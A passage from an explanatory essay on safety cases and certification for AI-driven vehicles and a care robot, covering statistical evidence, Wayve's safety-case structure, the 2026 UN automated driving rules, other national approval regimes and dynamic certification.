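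It also shows how easily evidence can fall short of the claim it supports. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the tests report averages. An average of 23.5 proves that some missions broke the limit, whereas an average of 15.5 does not prove that none did. The 60.2% is weak support for "at least 60%", because a vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would do that well in about 8% of such tests. (By the same reasoning, the 57.6% near the obstacle could be bad luck. A vehicle with a true rate of 60% would score that low about a quarter of the time.)

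The formal requirements also swap two states of the published model, in which state 2 is a collision and state 3 is arrival at the goal. Read literally, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions and arrival in at most 10%. The reported results match the intended meaning, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up. But a model checker would have verified the wrong property just as rigorously, so a safety case needs someone to compare each formula with the plain-language requirement it represents.

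### A driver with no separate parts

The care robot's risk table works because the robot has a detector, and engineers can count how often the detector is late. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the British company Wayve, use Wayve's driving system AV2.0 as their case study. In AV2.0, one neural network performs all the driving tasks.

Chen and colleagues divide the safety case by stages of work instead of parts of the car. They split the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into three phases (requirements, testing and operation after release), which together contain fifteen stages, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, the developer argues that the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation are suitable, and adds a measurement of each. That makes ten subcases per stage and at least 150 in all, not counting defeaters. They track the subcases in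 spreadsheets and plan to generate the diagrams automatically.

This structure works for any design, makes it hard to forget a stage, and lets an auditor find the document behind each claim. But most of the evidence in the published subcases concerns the quality of the work. For test planning, it includes the CVs of the test manager, the project manager and the quality lead, together with reports confirming that they are qualified. This supports the claim that competent people planned the tests, but it does not bear directly on whether the car will stop for a pedestrian. Training the network is part of the requirements phase rather than a phase of its own. Chen and colleagues call their current qualitative measures insufficient for complex evidence and want to develop numerical ones.

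I think the lack of modules is a large part of the difficulty, although Chen and colleagues do not put it that way. If the care robot had a single network from camera to wheels, nothing inside it would need to correspond to "resident at 3 m". The engineers could still require the robot to stop in time in all but one encounter in 2,500, but they could not assign that requirement to a smaller component and test it there. Changing any part of the behaviour would mean retraining the whole network, and evidence about braking for people might no longer hold after an update meant to improve parking.

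*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends restoring the boundaries, with large models helping to interpret the scene but not controlling the machine directly. A perception component would pass on an explicit description of each object, including its position, its uncertainty and the conditions under which the description is reliable. It would output "unknown" when those conditions fail. Engineers could then attach an assume–guarantee contract to the description. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in perception would also enter the description. The description may also omit something that a single network would have used. A developer who wants to keep the single network can put a safety filter with its own sensors around it and attach the requirement to the filter instead.

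### The United Nations rules for cars

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs. The rules contain no pass-fail driving test that is sufficient on its own for approval.

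Before approval, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, meaning documented responsibilities and procedures that cover the whole life of the product. According to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and submit a safety case for the entire driving task. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must show that its testing tools, including simulators, are credible and that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

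The system also has to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, but no reliable crash rate exists for competent and careful drivers, so the manufacturer will have to make the comparison situation by situation, for example by working out when an attentive driver would have braked.

After approval, the manufacturer must continuously monitor and report the performance of its vehicles, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system may not rely on learning that modifies it in real time. A learned controller therefore changes only when the manufacturer updates it, so a safety case can refer to a fixed policy.

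The same requirements exist in two legal forms. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, Canada and China were among the 13 countries that voted for the global regulation. Each of them still has to write the rules into its own law.

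Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force as of October 2026. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless enough members object within six months (United Nations, 2026). The secretary of the responsible working party expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The drafting group is already preparing a second phase with at least two rounds of amendments. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

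### Other approval systems

In the US, by contrast, no federal authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection, not how well software drives. Afterwards, NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and orders recalls if necessary. Some states also require permits, as California did for Cruise. A company can therefore have a safety case, as Waymo does, that no federal official has approved.

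Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle before use, and only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act ties the safety principles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives, must supply information while it is in use, and can face penalties or lose the authorisation. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

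A care robot would normally come under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses conformity itself, but an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. The robot's person detector has a safety function because the brakes depend on it. It is debatable whether a network that stops learning before sale has "self-evolving" behaviour, and the answer could decide whether anyone outside the company examines it. Once in use, the machine must be able to record data about its software's safety decisions, and the records must remain available for a year.

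Aviation has the most demanding approval process and accepts the narrowest range of learned systems. In 2024 the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance for machine learning that assists a human or works with one. It requires *learning assurance*, a documented chain from the system's requirements through the data to the trained model, and continuing safety assessment in operation. The model has to stop learning before approval. Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which at first likewise covers only models trained in advance on labelled data. A policy that learned to fly by trial and error fits neither document well, because much of the argument they require is about the quality of a dataset.

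### Approval renewed through operation

All these systems depend to some extent on information that arrives after approval. *Dynamic certification* is built around this. The certificate lists the uses and surroundings in which a machine may operate, and the authority extends or shortens the list as evidence comes in. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes a research project on the idea at the University of Texas at Austin and five other universities. The researchers compare it to clinical trials, in which a treatment starts with limited use and is used more widely as evidence accumulates. They do not aim to declare a system absolutely safe.

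The care robot could begin in one corridor at 0.4 m/s with a carer walking beside it. After enough encounters it might drive alone, then faster, then in other corridors. If residents turned out to walk faster than 1.6 m/s, or a new floor reduced braking, the permitted speed would fall.

The argument for this approach is strongest where the evidence cannot exist before deployment. Recordings made without the robot do not show how residents react to it, and Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses came to light in service. A certificate that nobody revisits also stays accurate only if the system does not change. Lee and colleagues point out that an application built on another company's AI model may change without notice to its owner when that company updates the model. If the care robot used such a model to plan its errands, an update might make its certificate inaccurate within months.

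A robot can qualify for the next stage through repeated attempts even if it never becomes safer. Suppose the rule requires 300 consecutive runs without contact, and after every contact the developer changes the software and restarts the count. If the changes have no effect and the true contact rate stays at 1%, the robot will still pass eventually, after an average of about 1,900 runs and 19 contacts with people. Its final 300 runs would look the same as those of a much safer robot. An authority can limit this risk by fixing the rule in advance and making it stricter at each attempt. For example, it could allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a robot with a 1% contact rate on the first attempt, and halve that chance on each later attempt. The first attempt would then require 368 consecutive runs without contact, and the second 437. The authority also has to count failed attempts, so the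 developer must be required to report them.

The people in the corridor bear the risk while the authority learns whether the robot is safe. Over the 30,000 runs needed to support the home's limit, a robot ten times worse than the limit would touch about 30 people if nobody stopped it earlier. Suspending operation after the first contact reduces this to one, after 1,000 runs on average, but this rule will also suspend many good robots at some point. The comparison with clinical trials is weakest here, because patients in a trial have agreed to take part, often in the hope of a benefit, while visitors in the corridor and pedestrians crossing a road have not, and a resident with dementia may be unable to. Proofs, simulations and tests with volunteers should therefore come first, and the early stages should limit how much harm one failure can do, for example by running the robot at 0.4 m/s, where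 a collision is much less likely to knock somebody over than at 1.0 m/s.

Finally, the developer usually owns the evidence. The UN rules help by requiring vehicles to store data, but a log of only what the software registered will not show a person the software failed to detect. Investigators need the camera and laser data from the moments around an incident. They also need a reason to look that does not depend on the developer, which in Austin came from cameras on the school buses.

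A care home could check the manufacturer's count independently by asking its staff to keep their own list of near-contacts. Suppose the manufacturer reports 8 in a month, the staff record 10, and 4 events appear on both lists. The manufacturer then caught 40% of the events the staff recorded. If its 8 reports are also 40% of all near-contacts, there were about 20, and 6 of them appear on neither list. The estimate is too low if both lists tend to miss the same events, such as those at night.
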